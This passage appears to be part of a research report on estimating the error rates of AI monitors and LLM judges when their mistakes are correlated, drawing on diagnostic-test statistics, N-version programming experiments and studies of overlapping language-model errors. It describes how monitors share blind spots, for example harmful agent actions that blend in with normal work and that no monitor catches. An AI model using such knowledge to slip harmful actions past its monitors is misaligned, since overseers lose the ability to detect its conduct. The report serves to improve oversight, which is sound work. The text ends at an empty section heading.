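Platanios and colleagues counted the equations and the unknowns. With N monitors, the agreement rate of each group of two or more gives one equation, for a total of 2^N − N − 1. The unknowns are each monitor's error rate and each group's joint error rate, for a total of 2^N − 1. Three monitors give 4 equations for 7 unknowns, and eight give 247 equations for 255 unknowns.

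N monitors always give N equations too few, and the real shortage is larger because some equations repeat others. For example, three monitors with yes-or-no verdicts either all agree or split two against one, so the pairwise agreement rates already determine how often all three agree. Without the repeats, eight monitors provide only 127 equations.

As with two monitors, many different error rates therefore fit the same data. In the example, all three monitors agree on 71.2% of cases, and each is outvoted by the other two on 9.6%. If the outvoted monitor is always wrong, each monitor's error rate is 9.6% when the unanimous verdicts are all correct, 20% when all three are wrong together on 10.4% of cases, and 40% when they are wrong together on 30.4%. A fourth monitor with the same weaknesses would repeat their shared mistakes and make the wrong verdicts look better supported.

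### Choosing the least dependent answer

Platanios and colleagues propose relaxing the independence assumption by choosing the error rates closest to independence among all those that fit the agreement rates. For each group of judges, their method takes the difference between the joint error rate and the product of the individual error rates. It then minimises the sum of these squared differences, while keeping every judge's error rate below 50%.

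They tested this on NELL's phrase classifiers, adding a fourth classifier that used spelling. The estimated error rates were off by about 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the three-judge formula. The method also ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. With only 50 phrases per category, it was off by 0.8 points.

These results are impressive because the classifiers' errors were far from independent. On average, the joint error rates differed from the rates expected under independence by about eight times the expected rates. But shared mistakes can still be rare when this ratio is large. With independent errors, two classifiers that each err on 3% of phrases would both err on 0.09%. Adding eight times that rate brings the total to only about 0.8%.

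The method did less well on brain recordings. Eight people read a chapter of a novel in a scanner, and classifiers predicted which of two passages matched a recording. The estimated error rates were off by an average of 11 percentage points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

Choosing the least dependent answer fails on the three monitors with a phi of 0.4, because an error rate of 10.8% with no dependence fits their agreement rates perfectly. If a fourth monitor is wrong on the same 10.4% of cases as the others, and wrong alone on another 9.6%, the estimate becomes about 10.6%. The method works when shared mistakes are rare, but agreement rates alone aren't enough to confirm that they are.

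### Adding dependence to latent class models

Medical statisticians face the same problem because several tests may miss the same mild infection. They have extended latent class models in two main ways. One adds a term for each pair of tests that tend to err together. The other gives each patient a hidden characteristic, such as disease severity, that affects how likely several tests are to detect the disease. For AI monitors, a similar characteristic might be how well an agent's harmful action blends in with its normal work.

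Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated groups of 500 patients who each took five tests. Four were blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients, and the fifth was a culture test with independent errors. A model that assumed independence overestimated the culture test's false alarm rate, making the test look worse than it was, as happened with monitor 3. The model's 95% interval contained the true rate in only 8% of simulations, compared with 97% for a model that allowed the blood tests to share misses.

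Allowing for shared misses when there were none made the estimates at most 2% less precise, so Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure it exists. They also found that wrongly assuming independence harmed the estimates much less than treating one imperfect test as always correct.

However, someone has to choose which dependence terms to include. With four tests, the data can support at most six extra terms, but there are 12 possible ones, because each of the six pairs of tests needs one term for shared misses and another for shared false alarms.

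The estimate can change considerably depending on which mistakes we assume the tests share. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed test results from 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Assuming that the blood tests shared only misses, they estimated the culture test's miss rate at 40%. The estimate was 26% assuming only shared false alarms, and 33% assuming both. The model with both kinds of shared error predicted the data best, but the other two did nearly as well.

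Fitting a model that assumes independence and looking for tests that agree more than it predicts can lead to the wrong choice of terms. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tried this on 504,000 simulated datasets. Each had four tests, and only tests 1 and 2 shared mistakes, all of them misses. The most sensitive check flagged that pair in 12% of the datasets and flagged tests 3 and 4, whose errors were independent, in 65%.

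One of their examples shows how this happens. All four tests are right 90% of the time, so any pair with independent errors agrees on 82% of patients. Shared misses raise the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The model accounts for most of this increase by overestimating the accuracy of tests 1 and 2 and underestimating that of tests 3 and 4. It then predicts 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, which actually agree on 82%, so they appear to be the pair with unexplained agreement. The check did identify the right pair in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the other two.

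Across all simulations, the independence model underestimated the miss rates of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9 percentage points, and in some datasets by 40. Its 95% intervals contained the true miss rates only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, coverage fell to about 5%, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

Researchers can estimate error rates more accurately if they know which tests share mistakes. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated data modelled on real studies and found that accounting for the pairs of tests that share mistakes greatly reduced the bias. But these models need a lot of data. In simulations based on childhood tuberculosis tests, even the correct model underestimated two of the miss rates by about 7 percentage points with 2,000 patients. The bias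 was much smaller with 5,000.

For cases where the dependent pairs are unknown, they included every pair and used statistical assumptions that pull each dependence term towards zero unless the data strongly support it. This worked reasonably well when the tests shared only misses. When four of five tests shared both misses and false alarms, 22% of the fitted models did not converge. With 2,000 patients, those that did converge identified only 13–15% of the real dependence terms. A model with every pairwise term has 31 unknowns, and five tests provide only 31 facts from which to estimate them. Monitors could also share both kinds of error, so this harder case is the relevant one for them.

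### Treating disagreement as the error rate

Research on image classifiers in 2021 and 2022 took a different approach. Jiang and Baek trained the same neural network twice on the same data, changing only the random choices made in training, and found that the two copies disagreed about as often as each was wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, networks with different random starting points had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. Networks trained on separate data had an error rate of 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%.

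This was surprising because nothing forces the two rates to match. For two equally accurate models with yes-or-no verdicts, the identity shows what the result requires. The disagreement rate is 2e − 2e₁₂, and this equals e only if

e₁₂ = e ÷ 2

Exactly half of each model's errors must be shared with the other. If both models err on 20% of cases, they must be wrong together on 10%, which is a phi of 0.375. The three monitors with a phi of 0.4 happen to be close to this, so their disagreement rate of 19.2% is a good estimate of their error rate. If phi were 0.8, they would disagree on only 6.4% of cases, and if their errors were independent, they would disagree on 32%. (The one-half rule doesn't apply to CIFAR-10 itself, because with ten categories two networks can both be wrong and still disagree.)

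Jiang and Baek proved that the disagreement rate between training runs equals their error rate, on average over runs, if the runs are calibrated as a group. For yes-or-no verdicts, calibration means that among cases that 70% of runs call harmful, 70% are harmful. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such a case with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. A single run is wrong with the same probability, because the correct answer is "harmful" 70% of the time, just as a second run's verdict would be.

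Calibration is a strong assumption about monitors. It requires that 10% of the cases that 10% of the monitors flag are harmful, and that no case is harmful if none of the monitors flag it. Assuming calibration therefore means assuming that the monitors have no shared blind spot.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and Baek acknowledge this, but suggest that it may be safe to assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data.

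Kirsch and Gal tested that suggestion with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on images like those in training, and it was worse overall on a dataset that included images from another source. The error rate still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, so disagreement was informative, but calibration didn't explain why. Jiang and Baek's tests on unfamiliar data had mixed results. For example, disagreement was a poor guide to the error rate when networks trained on photographs had to classify cartoons or sketches.

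*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) takes a more cautious approach to unfamiliar data. It looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on familiar data but disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. The increase in disagreement is then an upper limit on how much the first classifier's error rate has risen. This holds only if the correct answers don't differ from the first classifier's verdicts more than the second classifier's verdicts do. The paper argues that this assumption is reasonable because nobody chose the correct answers to make the classifier fail.

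### Modelling dependence between language models

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use Ising models to represent dependence between language models that act as judges. Ising models come from physics, where they describe magnets that influence one another. Here, each judge has its own tendency to flag a case, and each pair of judges has a number for how strongly the two tend to flag together or avoid doing so. These pairwise numbers are the same for harmful and harmless cases in the simpler version of the model, but can differ in the fuller version.

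Their first example shows that assuming independence can reverse the best verdict, even when every judge's miss rate and false alarm rate is known exactly. Half the cases are harmful. Judge 1 passes a case, and judges 2 and 3 flag it. Assuming independence gives a 96.8% probability that the case is harmful, but the true probability is 3.8%. Judge 2 flags 38% of harmful cases and judge 3 flags 25%, so if they were independent, they would both flag about 10%. In fact, they almost never flag the same harmful case, but they both flag about 1% of harmless cases, so a case they both flag is probably harmless.

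The example is extreme. Judges 1 and 3 are worse than chance, since they flag over 90% of harmless cases and less than 30% of harmful ones, and this combination of verdicts occurs in only about one case in 400. Across all combinations, the best rule is wrong on 13.8% of cases, and the rule that assumes independence is wrong on 16.2%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that errors from shared mistakes can persist however many judges there are, even if each is better than chance. For an example that meets the theorem's conditions, suppose a very large panel judges every case. In 85% of harmful cases, about 93% of the judges flag the case. In the other 15%, most judges make the same mistake and only 7% flag it. When a case is harmless, 25% of the judges flag it. Each judge catches about 80% of harmful cases, but a rule that assumes independence treats fewer flags as stronger evidence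 that a case is harmless. It therefore misses the 15% of harmful cases that only 7% of judges flag, and adding judges doesn't help.

A rule that accounts for the dependence can also treat an unusually low number of flags as a sign of harm, and its error rate approaches zero as the panel grows. This is possible only because shared misses and harmless cases get different numbers of flags. If 25% of the panel flagged harmless cases too, no rule could separate them from the shared misses.

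A test of whether modelling dependence helps in practice used six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks. The models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was accurate. None of the methods used the correct answers to learn how to combine the verdicts.

| Accuracy of the combined verdict | Passages | Comments | Summaries |
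|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same dependence for both classes | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different dependence for each class | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The fuller Ising model's combined verdicts were more accurate than the weighted vote's by 7 or 8 percentage points on every task, but this doesn't show that the model correctly estimated each judge's error rate. With six judges, it has 63 facts to fit 43 unknowns, a larger surplus than the medical models had with four or five tests. About half the comments were toxic and about half the summaries were wrong, whereas most monitors look for something much rarer.

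### Which shared mistakes leave a trace

With three monitors, estimating the error rates uses all the data, leaving none to detect shared mistakes. With four or more, mistakes shared by only some of the monitors can be detectable. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking for correlations that remain after the model has accounted for uncertainty about the true verdicts. In the 2024 simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, a check of this kind detected a problem in 59% of datasets with 500 patients and 87% of those with 5,000. It was much less reliable at identifying which tests were responsible.

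A poor fit also doesn't show how far off the estimated error rates are. In Okkaoglu and colleagues' 2026 simulations based on HIV tests, the independence model fitted badly but still estimated the error rates without bias. Two of the four tests caught more than 99% of infections, which probably made it easy to tell who was infected despite the shared mistakes of the other two.

A model can also fit the verdicts perfectly and still give badly wrong error rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agent sessions are harmful, and 20 of those contain a kind of harm that no monitor recognises. The monitors respond to these 20 exactly as they do to harmless sessions. Each monitor catches 24 of the other 30, with independent errors, and false alarms are rare. A latent class model will count the 20 sessions as harmless, estimate a base rate of 3% and give each monitor a miss rate of 20%. The true base rate is 5%,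 and each monitor misses about 52% of the harmful sessions. The verdicts would look the same if those 20 sessions were harmless, so checking the model's fit could not reveal the problem, even if the company added more monitors with the same blind spot.

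## Why do separately built systems fail on the same inputs?

A company might try to avoid shared blind spots by having separate teams build its monitors. Software engineers proposed this approach for ordinary programs in 1978, and their experiments are the oldest direct evidence on whether it works.

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. All the programs run on every input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

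*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions two early systems that each compared just two programs. The wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnect if the programs' outputs differ too much, and a Swedish railway system turns the signals red if its programs disagree. The paper also describes a popular argument for testing software by comparing two programs' outputs. Determining the right output for thousands of test inputs takes a lot of work, so engineers would instead run both programs and assume that the output is correct whenever the programs agree. Estimating monitors' error rates from their agreement relies on much the same assumption, so shared mistakes undermine these estimates as well as the software tests.

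### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. This meant checking 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

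Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

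Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

Contact between the students is unlikely to explain the shared failures, because programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them.

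About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. One condition required checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the second program failed only on inputs where the first also failed.

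Programs can also fail on the same input because of different mistakes. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to their causes and found that apparently unrelated errors produced correlated failures. Some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of a program, so two programmers can get different parts wrong and their programs can still fail on the same input.

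### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students strongly criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes him as blaming a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". The critics also thought the programs were too small and the testing inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

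Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They added that the six-program study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. That study's 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, leaving the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

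The reply is convincing about independence, although all these university experiments used students and fairly small programs. Experience may do little to prevent shared faults. Of the 27 programmers, the one with the most real-time experience had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and that person's program had several faults that also appeared in others.

### Some inputs are harder than others

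Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been most difficult, and the answers were surprisingly similar. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make programs fail together, even if the programmers have no contact.

Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. Let q(x) be the share of them that fail on input x, and pick two at random. The first fails on x with probability q(x). The second also fails with probability q(x), because its selection doesn't depend on the first. Both therefore fail on x with probability q(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

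probability that both fail = mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while the other 10% are hard and half of all programs fail on each one. The average program then fails on 5% of inputs. Two programs both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 2.5% of all inputs, which is ten times the 0.25% that independence predicts. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 5% to 50%.

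In Knight and Leveson's experiment, pairs of programs failed together on an average of 13 of the million inputs. If failures had been independent, two programs with the average failure rate would have failed together on about 0.5. In the formula, the variance of q accounts for the difference. Phi for a randomly chosen pair is only about 0.02, but when failures are rare, even a correlation this small can make joint failures many times more common.

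Separately built monitors can miss the same harmful cases because some cases are harder to catch than others. Calculations that assume monitors make independent errors allow harmful cases to differ from harmless ones, but treat all harmful cases as equally hard. Suppose half of the harmful cases are blatant and 10% of monitors miss each one, while the other half are subtle and 70% of monitors miss each one. An average monitor misses 40% of harmful cases. On average, two monitors both miss 25%, compared with 16% if their errors were independent, even if the teams that built them have nothing in common.

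Varying difficulty also limits how much adding programs helps. A larger panel is more likely to get an input right if fewer than half of all programs fail on it, but more likely to get it wrong if more than half do. For example, if 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how variation in difficulty between inputs affects voting, using an invented population of programs with an average failure rate of 0.02%. If the programs failed independently, five voting together would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation they assumed, it takes 17 programs to achieve a failure rate that low.

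The model describes an average over many possible pairs, and a particular pair might never fail together. The model also can't supply the missing error rates, because estimating q(x) for a single input would require running many separately written programs on that input (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*).

### Using different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that people develop with different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own q, because an input that is hard with one method may be easier with another. The variance then becomes a covariance:

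probability that both fail = (mean of q for A) × (mean of q for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose that 10% of inputs involve awkward angles, another 10% involve awkward circles, and the remaining 80% cause no failures.

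| Share of programs that fail | Awkward angles | Awkward circles | Other inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 40% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Method B | 10% | 40% | 0% | 5% |

Two programs from method A fail together on 1.7% of inputs. One program from method A and one from method B fail together on only 0.8%, less than half as often. But 0.8% is still over three times the rate expected if their failures were independent, because the same 80% of inputs are easy for both methods. For the joint failure rate to fall below the independent rate, the methods would have to differ more. For example, if A's programs never failed on circles and B's never failed on angles, a program from each would never fail together.

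Negative covariance is rare in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in the Knight–Leveson data. They report a negative covariance in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they consider that experiment contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application.

If programs from method B fail much more often than those from method A, two A programs may be a better pair than one of each. When the methods are equally good, mixing them can be expected to help if the system needs only one working program, as when either of two protection systems can shut down a reactor. With majority voting among three programs, mixing methods is not guaranteed to help, and Littlewood and colleagues note that it can even make the system less reliable.

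### Programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running 23 different models. Each model attempted the program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests and went on to a million random inputs.

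Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, including all those written with Codex. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. The expected number is that high mainly because one program failed 10,469 times. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there were 419 joint failures, compared with 2.7 expected if they failed independently.

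Those 419 inputs account for nearly all the joint failures, and the published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on every one of them. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the shared failures were concentrated in two of them. These failures happened because many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle contains them.

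Changing the programming language did not prevent the mistake. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Comparing the two programs in such a pair would probably reveal no disagreement, because each condition is either true or false, so two programs that get the same condition wrong give the same answer.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake comes from a hard part, since the condition itself is clear. They found two other conditions ambiguous because the specification doesn't define how to compare angles, and two reasonable methods give different results after rounding. A company could fix such ambiguity by rewriting the specification, but it is less clear how to stop several models from making the same geometry mistake.

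Clear specifications didn't make failures independent in a larger study either. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, which have precise instructions and a single correct behaviour. The models wrote in five programming languages and received three kinds of prompt. Most were small or older models, and none was among the strongest available. After programs that failed basic tests were discarded, 65.9% of pairs of the remaining programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the figure was 71.8%.

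These percentages don't show that the models share a defect, because the calculation of chance treats all tests within each group as equally hard. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, programs with nothing in common also fail together if some tests are harder than others. On the same tests, failures overlapped more between programs from the same model than between programs from different models, so the model makes some difference beyond the difficulty of the tests. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

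Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different failures can have the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. Two monitors that miss different cases may likewise share a weakness that could make them fail together on a future case.

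### Useful without being independent

Programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and still be much more reliable as a group than alone. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about 1. Voting prevented most failures, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40. In the NASA-led experiment, voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

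Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Separating the 419 shared inputs from the rest shows where the improvement came from:

| Average failures in a million inputs | Single program | Group of three |
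|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | less than 1 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures that occurred in only one program, but only about a sixth of those that 18 programs shared. It reduced the shared failures only because fewer than half the programs had the fault. If 30 of the 48 programs had made the circle mistake, voting would have made those failures more common.

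The improvement was smaller in the study by Nogueira and colleagues. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five, which was 43–44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was only 27% with three programs and 24% with five. For the pair of models whose failures overlapped least, it was 59% with three and 69% with five.

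No combination of models did better than the best single model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Similarly, six of Knight and Leveson's students wrote programs that never failed, and no group of three could improve on that. But finding the best program requires knowing the right answers. Someone who can't tell which program is best may still do better with a vote than by picking one at random.

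The same applies to monitors. Take the two monitors that each miss 40% of harmful cases, with 25% missed by both. If a flag from either one is enough to stop an action, adding the second monitor reduces misses from 40% to 25%. That may well be worth the extra false alarms, even though the monitors' errors are correlated. But a company that multiplied the two miss rates would report that only 16% of harmful cases get through.

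## How much do the errors of language models overlap, and does shared training explain it?

Many AI monitors are language models. Different companies build these models but train them on much of the same public text, and some also train them on other models' outputs. Researchers have measured how much the models' errors overlap, mostly with exam questions because those come with answer keys.

### Measuring overlap

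The share of questions on which two models agree is a poor measure of how much their errors overlap, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them if their errors are independent. Two models that guess at random agree on only 50%, even though their errors are also independent.

An alternative is to take only the questions that both models get wrong and measure how often they pick the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On questions with four options, two models that pick wrong options at random will match a third of the time. The measure shows how similar two models' mistakes are, but not how often both models fail on the same question. It also can't distinguish between pairs of monitors that only flag or pass, because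 two wrong verdicts on the same case are always identical and every pair would score 100%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions and adjust for accuracy:

index = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ and questions with k options, it is

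chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) ÷ (k − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions on which both choose the same wrong option. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Their chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, the index is 0.28. Two models with 50% accuracy have a chance agreement of 33.3%, so their index is the same if they agree on 52% of questions.

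The full version replaces each model's single answer with the probabilities it gives to all the options. Two models that are almost evenly split between the same two options then count as similar, even if they choose different ones.

For flag-or-pass verdicts from two monitors with equal error rates, the index equals phi. For example, each pair of the three monitors with 20% error rates and a phi of 0.4 agreed on 80.8% of cases. Chance agreement was 68%, so their agreement exceeded chance by 12.8 percentage points out of a possible 32, which gives an index of 0.4.

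### Two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues took their data from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers open models, including many that individuals have adapted from a larger developer's model. Stanford's HELM also includes closed models. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much more often two models gave the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or an architecture, or if they were more accurate.

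| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Increase for the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase for the same architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Increase if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

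Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance. On HELM, the models' accuracy affected this overlap far more than whether they came from the same company. Two accurate models from different companies would typically share more wrong answers than two models of average accuracy from the same company.

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer both failed on about 22% of HELM's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models, so a buyer could have chosen them for their different makers and still got nearly identical errors.

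Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their index. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped. Someone who picks the most accurate models as monitors may therefore also be picking the ones whose mistakes are most alike.

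A higher index doesn't necessarily mean more joint failures, though. If two monitors each err on 40% of cases and phi is 0.2, both err on about 21%. If two better monitors each err on 10% and phi is 0.5, both err on 5.5%. Assuming independence would give joint error rates of 16% for the first pair and 1% for the second, so it underestimates the better pair's rate by a much larger factor.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

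Overlap between a judge and the model it judges also matters, because a judge is likely to approve a mistake it would make itself. Kim and colleagues used one strong model at a time as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

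Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others on 8,707 questions. The judged models answered in their own words, and the judges decided whether each answer was right without seeing the correct answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, getting 51% right compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

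The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across all the judges. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models both score higher and are more similar to accurate judges. The correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjustment for accuracy. Nobody has shown that similarity causes the higher scores. Goel and colleagues point out that showing this would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

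### Hard questions and tempting answers

Both measures of overlap treat all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. If some questions are harder for every model, models with nothing else in common will still fail together, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data to allow for this. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option, so their baseline also accounted for tempting wrong answers. Most of the excess overlap disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

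But their second experiment shows why that result doesn't establish independence. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, difficulty seemed to explain all the overlap. As they added other companies' models, overlap that difficulty didn't explain appeared among the OpenAI models. When similar models all get a question wrong because of a shared defect, the question looks hard, and only models without the defect can show that it is easier than it looks.

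The same thing happened in a test with 57 models that predicted people's incomes. The 40 random forests among them looked independent until Jo and colleagues added models that used other methods. These researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of joint errors. Records of right and wrong answers therefore can't be used to determine how much overlap comes from shared defects without an assumption about difficulty.

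The three-judge formula underestimates error rates when the judges' errors overlap, whatever the cause. The cause matters more when choosing a second monitor. A differently trained model may lack the first monitor's defects, but it will probably still struggle with cases that are hard for any monitor.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test whether two models fail together more often than question difficulty explains. They ran 18 models from six families on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. For each pair, they rated a question's difficulty by how many of the other 16 models failed on it, then estimated how likely each model in the pair was to fail at that difficulty. Their index measures how much more often the two fail together than they would if their errors were independent at those rates. It gives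 more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising.

The ten largest excesses were all statistically significant, and all came from pairs of Llama or Qwen models. Six of these pairs were within one family, and four combined a Llama model with a Qwen model. A second index measures how often models choose the same wrong option, adjusted for how often other models choose it. Five of the nine highest-ranked pairs on that index combined models from different companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5.

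The test can err in both directions. Sixteen models give only a rough measure of difficulty, so some of the excess may still be due to difficulty. But a mistake that nearly all 18 models make counts as difficulty, so the index largely misses it.

Kuai and colleagues then had three models judge answers to 1,000 other questions, on law and business. A judge's approvals were less reliable when the answers came from a model that shared more of its failures. The rank correlation was about 0.5 for both indices, and about 0.45 on a separate set of maths problems. The first index's correlations depend on giving easy questions extra weight, and fall to 0.29 and 0.03 without it. The reliability measure also doesn't adjust for the accuracy of the model being judged. A weaker model gives a judge more wrong answers to approve by mistake, which could explain part of the correlation.

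Adjusting for the overlap did little to improve the judges' combined verdicts. A majority vote of the three was right 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised this to 88.1%, and also reducing the weight of judges with overlapping errors raised it to 88.2%. Weighting by accuracy therefore accounts for 3.4 of the 3.5 percentage points that Kuai and colleagues report gaining over majority voting. With only three judges, there may have been little left to gain from reweighting.

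### A misleading correlation in forecasts

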